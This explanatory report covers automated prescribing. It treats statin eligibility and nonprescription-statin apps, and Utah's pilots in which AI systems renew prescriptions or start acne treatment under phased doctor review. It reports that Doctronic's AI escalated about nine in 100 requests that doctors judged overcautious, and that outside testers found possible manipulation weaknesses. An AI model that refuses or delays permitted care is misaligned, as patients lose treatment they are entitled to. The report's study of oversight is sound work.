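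Patients who clearly qualify for a statin may still need more than a prescription. Most people leave hospital after a heart attack with a statin prescription, so a heart attack survivor who isn't taking one may have stopped because of muscle pain. Software should ask about that before prescribing the same drug again. An LDL above 190 mg/dL often has an inherited cause, in which case the patient's children need testing too. It can also come from an underactive thyroid, which has its own treatment and makes muscle damage from statins more likely.

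In borderline cases, whether to take a statin depends on how the patient feels about a daily pill. Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, uses statins to explain why a single cutoff can't settle the decision. The ideal rule would use a patient's characteristics to choose the treatment with the best expected result for that patient, counting heart attacks, strokes and side effects, weighted by how much the patient minds each one. A cutoff such as 10% is a shortcut that can fail if the drug works better at some ages than others, or if the patient's priorities differ from those of the people who set it.

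A patient's own cutoff is easy to work out if they can say how large a benefit would make the pill worthwhile. If a statin cuts risk by a quarter, the cutoff is four times the smallest benefit they would accept. A woman who would take a statin for ten years only if it had at least a 2% chance of preventing a heart attack or stroke should start when her ten-year risk reaches 8%. Her neighbour, who would take it for a 0.5% chance, should start at 2%. Both answers are reasonable, but the guideline's 5% cutoff is too low for the first woman and too high for her neighbour.

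People differ widely in how much they mind taking a daily pill. In a 2015 US survey of 1,000 people, Hutchins and colleagues asked how much of their life they would give up to avoid taking one to prevent heart disease. About 70% wouldn't give up any, while 8% would give up as much as two years. Software could show patients their own risk and expected benefit and ask the same kind of question, though some would answer differently if it described the benefit as "a quarter less risk" instead of "two in a hundred".

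The hardest cases are younger adults with a low ten-year risk and a high 30-year one. A 45-year-old woman, for example, might have a risk of 2% over ten years and 12% over thirty. Doctors would need to treat 200 people like her for ten years to prevent one event, or 33 for thirty years if the statin keeps cutting the risk by a quarter. Even over thirty years, that is 1,000 years of pill-taking for each event prevented, twice as much as for the man at 8%.

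The argument for starting early is that plaque builds up over decades, so lowering LDL at 45 might do more good than lowering it at 65. This could well be right, but statin trials typically lasted about five years. Weisenthal notes that there may be little good evidence on statins for young, otherwise healthy people, and Diao and colleagues add that their surveys can't show whether PREVENT's 30-year forecasts are accurate. Most Americans aged 40 to 59 now meet the 30-year criterion. If software prescribed a statin whenever the guideline called it "reasonable", it would prescribe to millions of people based on the part of the guideline with the least direct evidence.

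### Statins without a prescription

Drug companies have tried for decades to sell statins to Americans without a prescription. In 2004 Britain let pharmacists sell a low dose of simvastatin after asking customers some questions, though few people bought it. In the US, the obstacle has been doubt about whether people can tell if the drug is right for them. Healio (2005) reports that FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 against nonprescription lovastatin. One adviser was convinced that the drug was safe and effective for the intended customers but doubted that people could tell whether they were among them. The Hospitalist describes an earlier study of people who used nonprescription lovastatin, in which many had relied on a doctor's advice to decide. *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, also in The Hospitalist, reports that advisers voted 10 to 2 against approval when Merck tried again.

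Pfizer's attempt to sell Lipitor without a prescription failed because, in its study of 1,311 people, too few checked their cholesterol as directed after starting the drug and acted on the result (FDAnews' *Pfizer Stops OTC Lipitor Program in U.S. Following Trial Failure* (2015)).

All these attempts relied on the label. AstraZeneca, which makes Crestor, paid for two studies in which a web application assessed whether people qualified for rosuvastatin at 5 mg a day. Users typed in their medical history, drugs, blood pressure and cholesterol. The app applied the 2018 guideline and gave one of three answers: the drug was suitable, it was unsuitable, or the person should ask a doctor, which is a form of escalation.

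#### The 2021 study

The first study tested only the app's answers, and nobody took the drug. Its 500 participants came from the general public, so most didn't qualify. Cleveland Clinic's *Technology-Assisted Approach Shows Success in Pinpointing Candidates for Nonprescription Statin Therapy* reports that the app's answer matched a clinician's assessment for 96.2% of the participants.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because an app that rejected everyone would have agreed with the clinicians about 92% of the time. The app and the clinicians agreed on 458 people who should not get the drug and only 23 who should. The app wrongly rejected 14 people and wrongly approved three, although all three would have benefited from treatment anyway. The study couldn't show whether the app's rules were any good, because the clinicians reached their verdicts by entering verified facts into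 the same app. It measured whether people enter their details correctly, which 81% did on every question.

#### TACTiC

The second study, TACTiC, ran from July 2021 to March 2023 and let people buy the drug. Cleveland Clinic's *Web App Enables Safe, Effective Nonprescription Statin Use* describes its design. Of 12,624 people who completed the app's questions, 10,332 learned that they should not use the drug. The app sent everyone else to a virtual visit with a clinician who didn't know what they had entered. The clinician interviewed them and judged their eligibility using verified blood tests and blood pressure. In all, 1,196 people took part.

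Those who qualified could order up to 90 days of pills at a time, at their own expense. Before each new order, they had to answer a shorter set of questions so the app could stop the supply if, for example, they had started a drug that interacts with rosuvastatin. After six months they had another interview with a clinician.

The app's first answer matched the clinician's for 90.7% of participants, and the final result matched for 98.1%. Average LDL fell by 35.5%, from 140 to 88 mg/dL. Participants took about 95% of their pills, and 83.8% had their cholesterol measured again, the step at which Pfizer's attempt had failed. There were 27 serious adverse events, including one sudden death, and the investigators judged that the drug had caused none of them (American College of Cardiology's *TACTiC* (2024)).

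These results are encouraging, especially the fall in LDL, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about who should qualify. But the app's first answer differed from the clinician's for about 111 people, or one in eleven. No clinician checked the 10,332 people the app turned away, so the study can't show how many of them would have benefited. The study also had no comparison group (AstraZeneca, *Technology-Assisted Cholesterol Trial in Consumers (TACTiC)*). It was open only to English readers with internet access (Halsey, 2024, *Novel Web Tool Determines Consumer Eligibility for OTC Statin*), and people who answer an advertisement about heart health and pay for their own pills are probably more diligent than most. With 1,196 people over six months, it was too small to detect rare muscle damage.

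The guideline has changed since, so an app based on the 2018 rules would now use a retired equation. AstraZeneca could quickly program the new equation, but the 90.7% figure was measured with the old version of the app, and a different set of people would qualify under the new one.

### Where the FDA stands

The FDA now has a route for this kind of product. Its rule on an "additional condition for nonprescription use" lets a company sell a drug without a prescription if customers must first complete an extra step, such as a questionnaire, that shows the drug is right for them. After delays, the rule took effect on 27 May 2025 (Hayes, 2025, *Convergence*). An applicant first has to show that an ordinary label isn't enough (Citeline, *Statin In Technology-Assisted OTC Study May Be First To Take 'Fail-First' Step*). For a statin, the applicant could cite five failed attempts to win approval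 for nonprescription sale.

In mid-2026 the FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product with an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024) still said the agency had approved no drug under the rule. GoodRx, a drug-price website, thought AstraZeneca might apply for approval of low-dose Crestor. In December 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to widen access to nonprescription drugs. FDA Law Blog's *Here's Looking at You, OTC Drugs* (2025) suggests that the lack of new products may have been one reason for the request.

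Marty Makary, who headed the FDA until he resigned in May 2026, wanted to go much further. That February he argued that every drug should be available without a prescription unless it is unsafe, addictive or needs monitoring (Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA to drop 2-study requirement, eyes broader OTC access*). Whether a statin would qualify depends on whether a repeat cholesterol test counts as monitoring. The FDA has also asked for comments on letting companies other than a drug's original maker apply to sell it without a prescription (RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on Rx-to-non-Rx switches using the 505(b)(2) pathway*). That could matter for rosuvastatin, because many firms make it as a generic and AstraZeneca, its original maker, has less reason to promote it than it once did.

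Under this route, the customer legally makes the decision. In practice, the app decides who may buy the drug. Customers can't overrule a refusal, but they can still choose not to buy the drug if the app approves them.

### Pharmacists with an algorithm

Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, has tested a different way to take doctors out of routine cholesterol treatment. Blood, Cannon and colleagues (2023) describe a remote program for high cholesterol and high blood pressure that enrolled 10,803 patients between 2018 and 2021, 8,103 of them for cholesterol. Staff without a clinical licence, called navigators, contacted patients, explained treatment and arranged blood tests. An algorithm based on guidelines set out the next drug and dose. Pharmacists followed it when prescribing, and cardiovascular specialists were available for difficult cases.

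After a year, LDL had fallen by 37.5 mg/dL in patients who let the program manage their drugs and by 10.2 mg/dL in those who received only education. The researchers didn't assign patients to these groups at random, and people who chose education may have been less willing to take any drug, so the program probably accounts for only part of the difference. Results were similar across racial groups and for patients who preferred a language other than English, a group TACTiC excluded.

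The program shows that a written algorithm can cover most routine decisions about cholesterol drugs, but the pharmacists may still have been needed. They could notice an odd test result or learn that a patient had stopped taking a listed drug months ago. The study didn't measure how often they departed from the algorithm, which would be the most useful number for anyone who wants to automate their part.

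### Wrong prescriptions and missing ones

If software wrongly prescribed a statin to 1,000 people whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is only 2%, and they took it for ten years, about five of them would avoid one. The pooled trials suggest that the drug would cause muscle pain or weakness, usually mild, in about 11 of them in the first year. About one would have serious muscle damage over the ten years. About ten extra people would develop diabetes, mostly people whose blood sugar was already close to the diagnostic limit. Whether the group would be better or worse off overall is debatable, so a moderate error in the risk estimate does little harm.

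If the software missed a contraindication, such as cyclosporine in a transplant patient prescribed rosuvastatin, the patient could suffer muscle breakdown severe enough to damage the kidneys. Developers should therefore put most of their effort into ensuring the software has an accurate list of the patient's drugs and illnesses, which would improve safety much more than perfecting the risk score.

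Undertreatment is the larger problem. According to Diao and colleagues, 74.5 million American adults either take a statin or meet the guideline's firm criteria for one, but only 52.9% of them take one, leaving about 35 million who do not. Including people covered by the guideline's weaker recommendations raises that number to about 68 million. Among the 35 million, the median ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 6.7%. If all of them had that risk and took a statin that cut it by a quarter, they would have nearly 600,000 fewer heart attacks and strokes over ten years.

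Software couldn't prevent all of those events. Some of the 35 million people have already turned down a statin or stopped taking one, and many new users would stop within a year or two. But if software reached one in ten of the 35 million, it could prevent tens of thousands of events. Few clinics have the staff to contact that many people.

Weisenthal warns that a model trained to imitate clinicians learns what they do, whether or not it helps patients. Doctors leave about half of eligible people untreated, so a language model trained on their records could learn to do the same. Software that follows explicit rules avoids this problem, and a language model could still help by finding a family history in old notes.

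### A verdict by patient group

| Patient | Could software start a statin without a clinician's review? |
|---|---|
| Has had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery | Yes, if the patient has never stopped a statin because of side effects |
| LDL of 190 or more | Yes, after a thyroid test and with a referral to look for an inherited cause |
| Aged 40 to 75 with diabetes | Yes, after the usual checks |
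| Aged 40 to 75 with a ten-year risk of 5% or more | Yes, if the patient chooses it after seeing the likely benefit |
| Ten-year risk of 3% to just under 5% | Not under the current US guideline, which calls for a discussion with a clinician |
| Under 60 with a low ten-year risk but a high 30-year risk | No, because the long-term evidence is too thin |
| Over 75 without artery disease | No |
| Pregnant, or with liver disease or an interacting drug | No; the software should pass the case to a clinician |

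The row for people over 75 conflicts with the new cutoffs if they are read literally. Age raises the risk estimate so much that, by Diao and colleagues' count, 94% of Americans aged 76 to 79 now take a statin or qualify for one. But in the pooled trials the benefit was weaker after 75, and people that age are more likely to be frail and to take several other drugs. A doctor might reasonably decide not to add a statin for a 78-year-old who keeps falling and already takes five other pills.

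For every "yes" in the table, cholesterol and kidney results should come straight from the laboratory, since typing errors caused the wrong answers in the 2021 study. The software should also order a second cholesterol test one to three months after the patient starts the statin. If LDL hasn't changed, the patient usually isn't taking the pills, and a pharmacist could call to find out why.

Prescribing software could also help people whose risk is too high for a nonprescription statin. The app in the 2021 study excluded anyone with a risk above 20%, because a low dose sold without a prescription isn't enough treatment for them. These people have the most to gain from a statin, and software with authority to prescribe could start them on a stronger one while they wait to see a doctor.

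## What happens when AI is allowed to renew, start or adjust prescriptions?

Utah was the first US state to let an AI take part in renewing prescriptions, and in October 2026 it became the first to let one prescribe a new treatment. Both programs begin with doctors approving every prescription, and the renewal program was still at that stage in August 2026. Headlines nevertheless described both as prescribing without doctors.

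Each company works under a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract in which Utah suspends specific state rules for a limited time. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms, and the agency that licenses the profession must also sign. Without this agreement, only doctors and some other licensed clinicians could authorize a prescription.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

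Doctronic runs a website where people discuss their symptoms with an AI and can pay $39 for a video visit with a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's pilot. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025.

The agreement lists 192 drugs that the AI may renew for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. They include five statins, most of the common blood pressure pills, antidepressants, inhalers, birth control pills and blood thinners. The AI may not renew controlled substances, such as opioids and ADHD stimulants, and it may not start a drug or change a dose. The list also includes a cough and cold medicine and methylprednisolone, a steroid that doctors often prescribe for six days, although the state presents the program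 as a service for chronic conditions. A patient who asks to renew either of these drugs probably has a new medical problem.

Suppose a woman has run out of refills for lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens an account, proves her identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle. The software reads the label and checks that the name is hers. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If she has a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

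Otherwise the AI interviews her. It confirms how and why she takes the drug, and asks whether the drug is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and any blood tests she should have had. Then it applies clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or escalates the case. Each renewal cost the patient $4 when the pilot began, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

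The AI has to hand the case to a doctor if the patient's answers conflict, if her case is complex or if the drug may be harming her. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can also send it to a doctor. After a limited number of renewals, she has to see a clinician. But the agreement gives no figures for any of this. It refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" without stating, for example, how high her blood pressure would have to be before a doctor took over.

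Doctors' involvement shrinks over three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

In phase 1 of Utah's Doctronic pilot, doctors review the AI's decisions before they take effect, so the AI makes no autonomous decisions until phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 10% of cases are checked in phase 2, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them.

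Utah has since made phase 1 harder to leave. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 renewals before it can advance, and the office has to approve the move. This is an improvement because only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners, so under the original rule the AI could have started renewing blood thinners on its own after 250 patients who had mostly asked for allergy tablets and blood pressure pills. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have to review 2,250 renewals before every class can advance.

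### What the first months showed

Early coverage of Utah's AI prescription renewals described the plan for the later phases as if it were already happening. The Utah Department of Commerce's news release of 6 January, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), described the system as "autonomous AI". Becker's, citing Politico, reported that it renewed prescriptions "without physician involvement", though the same article mentioned doctors' reviews of early cases. In April, state officials wrote in a letter, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that a doctor was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

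In May the state published results for the first five months. The numbers below, per 100 requests, are calculated from the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

| The AI's decision | The first doctor's view | Requests per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a lab result | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
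| Escalate | Thought the AI was too cautious | 9 |

The doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and 69% of its escalations. Across both, the agreement rate was about 85%.

The state also gave a figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two doctors considered appropriate. A second doctor reviewed a case only if the first had wanted more information, and agreed with the AI's recommendation in about two-thirds of those cases. The second review could only raise the figure, because it skipped the cases the first doctor had approved. If second doctors had also reviewed those cases and objected to one in twenty, both doctors would have approved only about 86% of the AI's recommendations.

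A more basic limit of all these percentages is that the doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI's interview missed that a patient had fainted last week, the doctor reading its notes wouldn't know either, and the doctor and the AI would agree. Testing the interview itself would require a doctor to question some of the same patients separately.

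The nine overcautious escalations per 100 take up doctors' time and make patients wait, but they are the right kind of error for a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. The state office has written that it is in no rush for that. Tuning would also weaken the evidence so far, because the 91% comes from the cautious version.

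About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient who ends up in hospital with a high potassium level may never connect it to a renewed prescription. Doctors also approved every prescription, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and a doctor.

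The office had no robust evidence of benefit either, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. It had heard anecdotally that patients liked the 24-hour service and the choice of languages. Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third drug, which suggests they find it convenient but doesn't show that they take their medicines more reliably.

In August the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare called the sample small and gave no case count, and the results came from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state had begun an independent review. The agreement's twelve-month term ended in late October. Doctronic could ask for an extension, but according to the state's FAQ, the office decides whether the pilot continues, and it is unclear whether it has granted one. Several months of prior review have therefore produced some evidence about how often doctors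 agree with the AI, but none about what happens when it renews a prescription alone.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. State officials refused the next day.

The board's complaint about process was justified, because its members learned of the pilot only after it had started. The officials answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the company had adopted many of their suggestions. They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting, but that has no bearing on whether the pilot is safe. Later events suggest that consulting the board earlier would have helped. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticized some drugs on the list, the state removed flecainide,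 which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause dangerous ones, and butalbital, a headache drug that can lead to dependence. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

The board's medical argument was that every refill calls for a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Many doctors' offices don't do this, though they should. A covering doctor often works through a queue of requests from colleagues' patients and approves most of them after a glance at the chart. Doctronic's interview covers nearly everything on the board's list every time.

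However, an interview can't replace a measurement. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. The patient could type in a reading from a home cuff, if she has one and uses it properly. For a drug meant to change a measurement such as blood pressure, requiring a recent reading before each renewal would be sensible, whoever approves it.

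The board also worried that patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The limit on renewals partly addresses this, but Doctronic can only continue a treatment or escalate to a clinician. A patient whose blood pressure is 145/90 on a low dose needs a higher dose, and a quick renewal could make it easier for her to put off the appointment where she would get it. The pilot should report how many of the patients whose prescriptions it renews are above their treatment target. The rate at which the AI and doctors agree won't show this if both consider the renewals acceptable.

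The officials only partly answered the letter's remark about "financial motivations." They wrote that the state has no interest in any company's profits, which may well be true, but Doctronic has an interest in its own. According to the state's FAQ, the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That seems unlikely to be entirely true, since a company that pays doctors to handle escalations saves money when there are fewer of them. The state can manage this conflict of interest by auditing escalations itself.

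The officials refused to suspend the pilot mainly because doctors were approving every renewal. That is a good reason in phase 1, but it doesn't apply to phase 2, which is what most critics are worried about. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to the state in May that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, asked the board in June to press for stronger safeguards. The state was probably right to keep collecting data under prior review, but it hasn't explained what results would justify ending that review. Doctronic's agreement lists measures to track, such as the agreement rate, but doesn't set a minimum for any of them.

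### Does the AI need the patient's full record?

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her kidney function, her last clinic blood pressure or a note that the hospital told her to stop a drug last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered in a memorandum of 6 May whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full electronic record from her usual provider.

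The office compared three policies. Under a hard requirement, the AI could renew a prescription only if it had retrieved the record or the patient had agreed to a free video visit with a Doctronic clinician. Under a soft requirement, Doctronic would recommend one of these on the first or second visit and ask patients who declined for a reason. The third policy was to change nothing. The office chose the soft requirement.

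The memorandum's best argument is that much ordinary prescribing also happens without the patient's full record, so it would be odd to hold an AI to a stricter standard. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without reaching the prescriber, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. But an emergency refill is temporary, and a pharmacist who knows the customer may notice that something is wrong. Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription for 90 days and then renew it again, and the memorandum acknowledges that a full record matters most in long-term treatment.

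The office also worried about access. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so many of them may have no record to retrieve. Under the hard requirement, these patients could have the free video visit instead, so the rule would exclude only people who refused both.

Another argument rests on a factual mistake. The memorandum states that the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, and concludes that a mandatory record would add little. In fact the signed list includes several of them:

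- levothyroxine, whose dose depends on thyroid tests
- metformin, which can be unsafe if the kidneys are failing
- lisinopril and spironolactone, which can each raise potassium to a dangerous level, especially together

The same memorandum names metformin as a drug for which kidney tests are relevant. The case for the soft requirement is much weaker without this argument.

The office's proposals for particular drugs came closer to a good answer. Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding, the AI would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, new painkillers and planned surgery. Any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, the patient would see a doctor at about 90 days, and current lab results would have to be on file. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the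 body's salts, the office proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also wanted to stop the AI from renewing short courses of steroids.

The same approach would work for the whole list. If a recent test could change the decision, as with metformin or spironolactone, the AI should have to see the result before it renews the prescription. It could renew an allergy tablet without one. This would protect the patients who most need the record and would inconvenience few others. So far, the only contract changes listed in the state's FAQ are the removal of the two drugs and the new threshold for leaving phase 1.

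The memorandum also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent some of those deaths, but the estimate also includes people who stop because they have side effects, can't afford the drug or feel fine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including cost.

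### August AI and Legion Health

Two other companies have agreements for renewals. Legion Health's agreement covers psychiatric drugs. August AI's, which Utah announced on 5 October 2026, covers about 148 drugs for long-term conditions (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary of the October agreements by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes a task for August AI that is much like Doctronic's. The AI verifies the patient's identity, compares the request with Surescripts and looks for drug interactions and gaps in treatment. Only adults whose condition is stable are eligible, and the AI can't change a dose.

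August AI also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, an important check when someone is renewing an antidepressant and one that a hurried doctor with a queue of refills would probably skip. But the screening is only useful if someone responds at once. A patient who tells an app at two in the morning that she is thinking about suicide needs to reach a person within minutes, which is much harder to arrange than a blood test.

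As with Doctronic, clinicians at first review every refill before it is issued, then move to reviewing refills afterward once the state approves in writing. There are no results yet. Since the two companies do nearly the same job, Utah could learn a lot by giving both systems the same set of test patients, including some with a hidden reason to refuse the refill.

### Starting a treatment for acne

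Nolla Health's pilot goes further, because its AI diagnoses patients and chooses a drug. The pilot began on 5 October 2026 and covers mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and photograph their faces from five angles. The software scores the acne, then uses the score and the patient's answers to pick a treatment. Patients check in weekly, and if the treatment isn't working, the case goes to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

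The AI can choose among eight drugs, all applied to the skin. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, which is the most effective drug for severe acne but causes serious birth defects. The AI can't prescribe anything if a patient has what the state calls a hard stop, such as pregnancy, breastfeeding, being under 18 or severe acne.

Oversight follows the same pattern as in Doctronic's pilot, with smaller numbers. For the first 100 patients, doctors review each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, the AI sends the prescription and a doctor reviews it within the week. After that, doctors check at least 10% a month. These figures come from HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). KSL puts the second group at about 500, perhaps because that stage ends at a total of 500 patients.

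Nolla's terms are stricter than Doctronic's original ones in two ways. Two doctors must approve each early prescription, and Nolla can advance only if the AI and the doctors agree in at least 95% of cases and the AI has missed no hard stops. The hard-stop requirement is more valuable than the agreement threshold, because even 99% agreement would not make up for prescribing a drug to a pregnant patient who should not have it.

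How Utah counts agreement could decide whether a company passes. Doctronic's 91% would fall short of the 95% threshold, but its 97%, which counts cases where at least one of two doctors approved, would clear it. Two doctors read each of Nolla's cases, so the state should decide in advance how to count a case when they disagree with each other. The stricter choice is to count a case as agreement only if both doctors would have written the same prescription.

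Nolla reports that its AI agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The company's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before launch. Agreement would be easier to reach on photographs that doctors had already identified as acne than on unsorted photographs from the public.

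Acne is a sensible place to start. The usual side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who dislikes them can stop treatment. A wrong diagnosis is the likelier problem. Rosacea and some rashes around the mouth can look like acne, and acne creams can make them worse. The patient would probably notice within a few weeks, and the weekly check-ins should bring her to a clinician. Undertreatment takes longer to notice. If the software scores severe acne as moderate, the patient could spend months on a gel while scars form.

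Cost also favors the pilot. Nolla charges about $5 a month, plus about $50 for custom-mixed medicines, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Many people with acne never see a dermatologist. The program can prescribe only creams and gels, and people can buy some of the ingredients without a prescription. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards it would need to practice medicine alone. He may be right about medicine in general, but that is a weak objection to a program this limited.

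Nolla met the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews. If a patient is seriously harmed, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, and doctors go back to approving every prescription.

### Adjusting doses

None of Utah's prescribing pilots lets software change a dose, even though there is better evidence for adjusting prescriptions than for renewing or starting them. UpDoc's insulin app already adjusts doses within limits that a clinician sets, and similar software could adjust doses of blood pressure medication.

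The closest evidence on blood pressure comes from patients who followed written rules themselves. In a British trial published in 2014, McManus and colleagues enrolled 552 people with high blood pressure who also had diabetes, kidney disease or a history of heart disease or stroke. Half agreed a three-step plan with their doctor. They measured their blood pressure at home, and if it stayed too high, they moved to the next step without another appointment. After a year, their systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers, averaged 128, compared with 138 for patients with usual care, and they had no more side effects.

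Software could follow such a plan more reliably than most people would, and it could remind patients to take the readings. The trial shows that patients can do well without a doctor reconsidering every step. But it doesn't prove that software would be safe in this role, because doctors wrote each plan for a patient they knew, and the patients were willing to manage their own treatment.

NYU Langone's leaders predict that software will soon work alone, but a person still approves each change that the hospital's blood pressure assistant proposes. The hospital could test the prediction by publishing how often staff reject the assistant's proposals and whether those rejections turn out to be right.

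#### Heart failure and ADVOCATE

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, is a harder test. Patients usually need several drugs, and doctors raise the doses in steps. Each step depends on blood pressure, pulse, kidney function and potassium, and a dose that helped last month can be too high after a stomach bug.

Frequent adjustment of prescriptions can benefit patients. In the STRONG-HF trial, published in 2022, Mebazaa and colleagues followed 1,078 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure. In one group, clinicians quickly raised drugs to full doses and saw patients often for examinations and blood tests. Within six months, 15.2% of that group had died or gone back to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of patients with usual care. The intensive group had more side effects, though not more serious ones. Few clinics can offer so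 many visits, so software that did part of the work could help many people. But the examinations and blood tests at those visits probably helped keep patients safe.

ADVOCATE, a program of the US research agency ARPA-H, is funding attempts to build such software. According to Fierce Healthcare, the program aims to produce AI agents that manage cardiovascular disease. UpDoc and Atman Health are among the companies involved.

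In Atman Health's design, a language model talks with the patient and a rule engine decides what to do about the drugs. Suppose a man reports that his shoes no longer fit. The language model would ask whether both feet are swollen, whether he is short of breath and what he weighs today. It would then pass the rule engine a short list of facts: swelling in both ankles, no breathlessness at rest, two kilograms heavier than on Monday. If a recent blood test showed safe potassium and kidney results, the rules might call for a higher dose of his diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water. If the test were too old, the rules would call for a new one. If he were struggling to breathe, the system would send him to hospital.

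As with similar systems, cardiologists can inspect the rules, but errors are most likely in the conversation. The man might say he is "a bit puffed" and the model might record no breathlessness. Developers should test the rules and the conversation separately, and focus mostly on how well the model turns rambling answers into facts. A scale and a blood pressure cuff that send their readings directly to the system would prevent some of these errors. ADVOCATE's plans also include a second AI to supervise the one that treats patients. Because language models tend to make the same mistakes, the second AI would be most useful if it worked from different information, such as the lab results.

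ADVOCATE is still a plan and has not yet shown that an AI can safely adjust heart failure drugs without a clinician's approval. The evidence for adjusting these drugs faster comes from trials in which clinicians made the adjustments.

### Renewing, adjusting and starting compared

The three decisions are easiest to compare for a single drug. In the table the drug is lisinopril, which Doctronic's AI may renew.

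| Decision | What could go wrong | How it might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing | The patient has become pregnant, or her kidneys have worsened since the last test | At the next visit or blood test, perhaps months later |
| Adjusting | Her blood pressure drops too low, or her potassium rises | A home cuff shows low pressure within days; only a blood test shows potassium |
| Starting | Any of these, or an allergic-type swelling of the throat, or she never had high blood pressure | The swelling is obvious, but unnecessary treatment may never come to light |

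Renewing a prescription is the least risky of the three. A doctor has already made the diagnosis, and the patient has tolerated the drug. A renewal is a mistake only if something has changed, so the AI mainly has to check for changes. Adjusting a dose is riskier because the new dose can cause a problem that the old one didn't, although frequent readings let the software correct the dose. Starting a drug is the riskiest, because the software has to make the diagnosis, check for contraindications and find out whether the patient wants the drug, with no record of how she responds to it.

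This ranking applies to one drug at a time, and the choice of drug often matters more than whether it is being renewed, adjusted or started. Starting an acne gel is safer than renewing apixaban for an 82-year-old whose kidneys are getting worse. Raising the dose of a heart failure drug can be riskier than starting a statin. Utah's pilots partly reflect this, since the only one that lets software start a drug is limited to skin products. A single agreement that covers both allergy tablets and blood thinners makes less sense, unless its rules for blood thinners are much stricter.

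Refusing a renewal can also do harm. A patient who suddenly stops taking apixaban has a higher risk of stroke, so a long wait for a clinician's review could be more dangerous than renewing the prescription. For drugs like this, the software should arrange a few days' supply while the patient waits, as Utah's pharmacists already can.

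## Does a clinician's review make an AI's decision safer?

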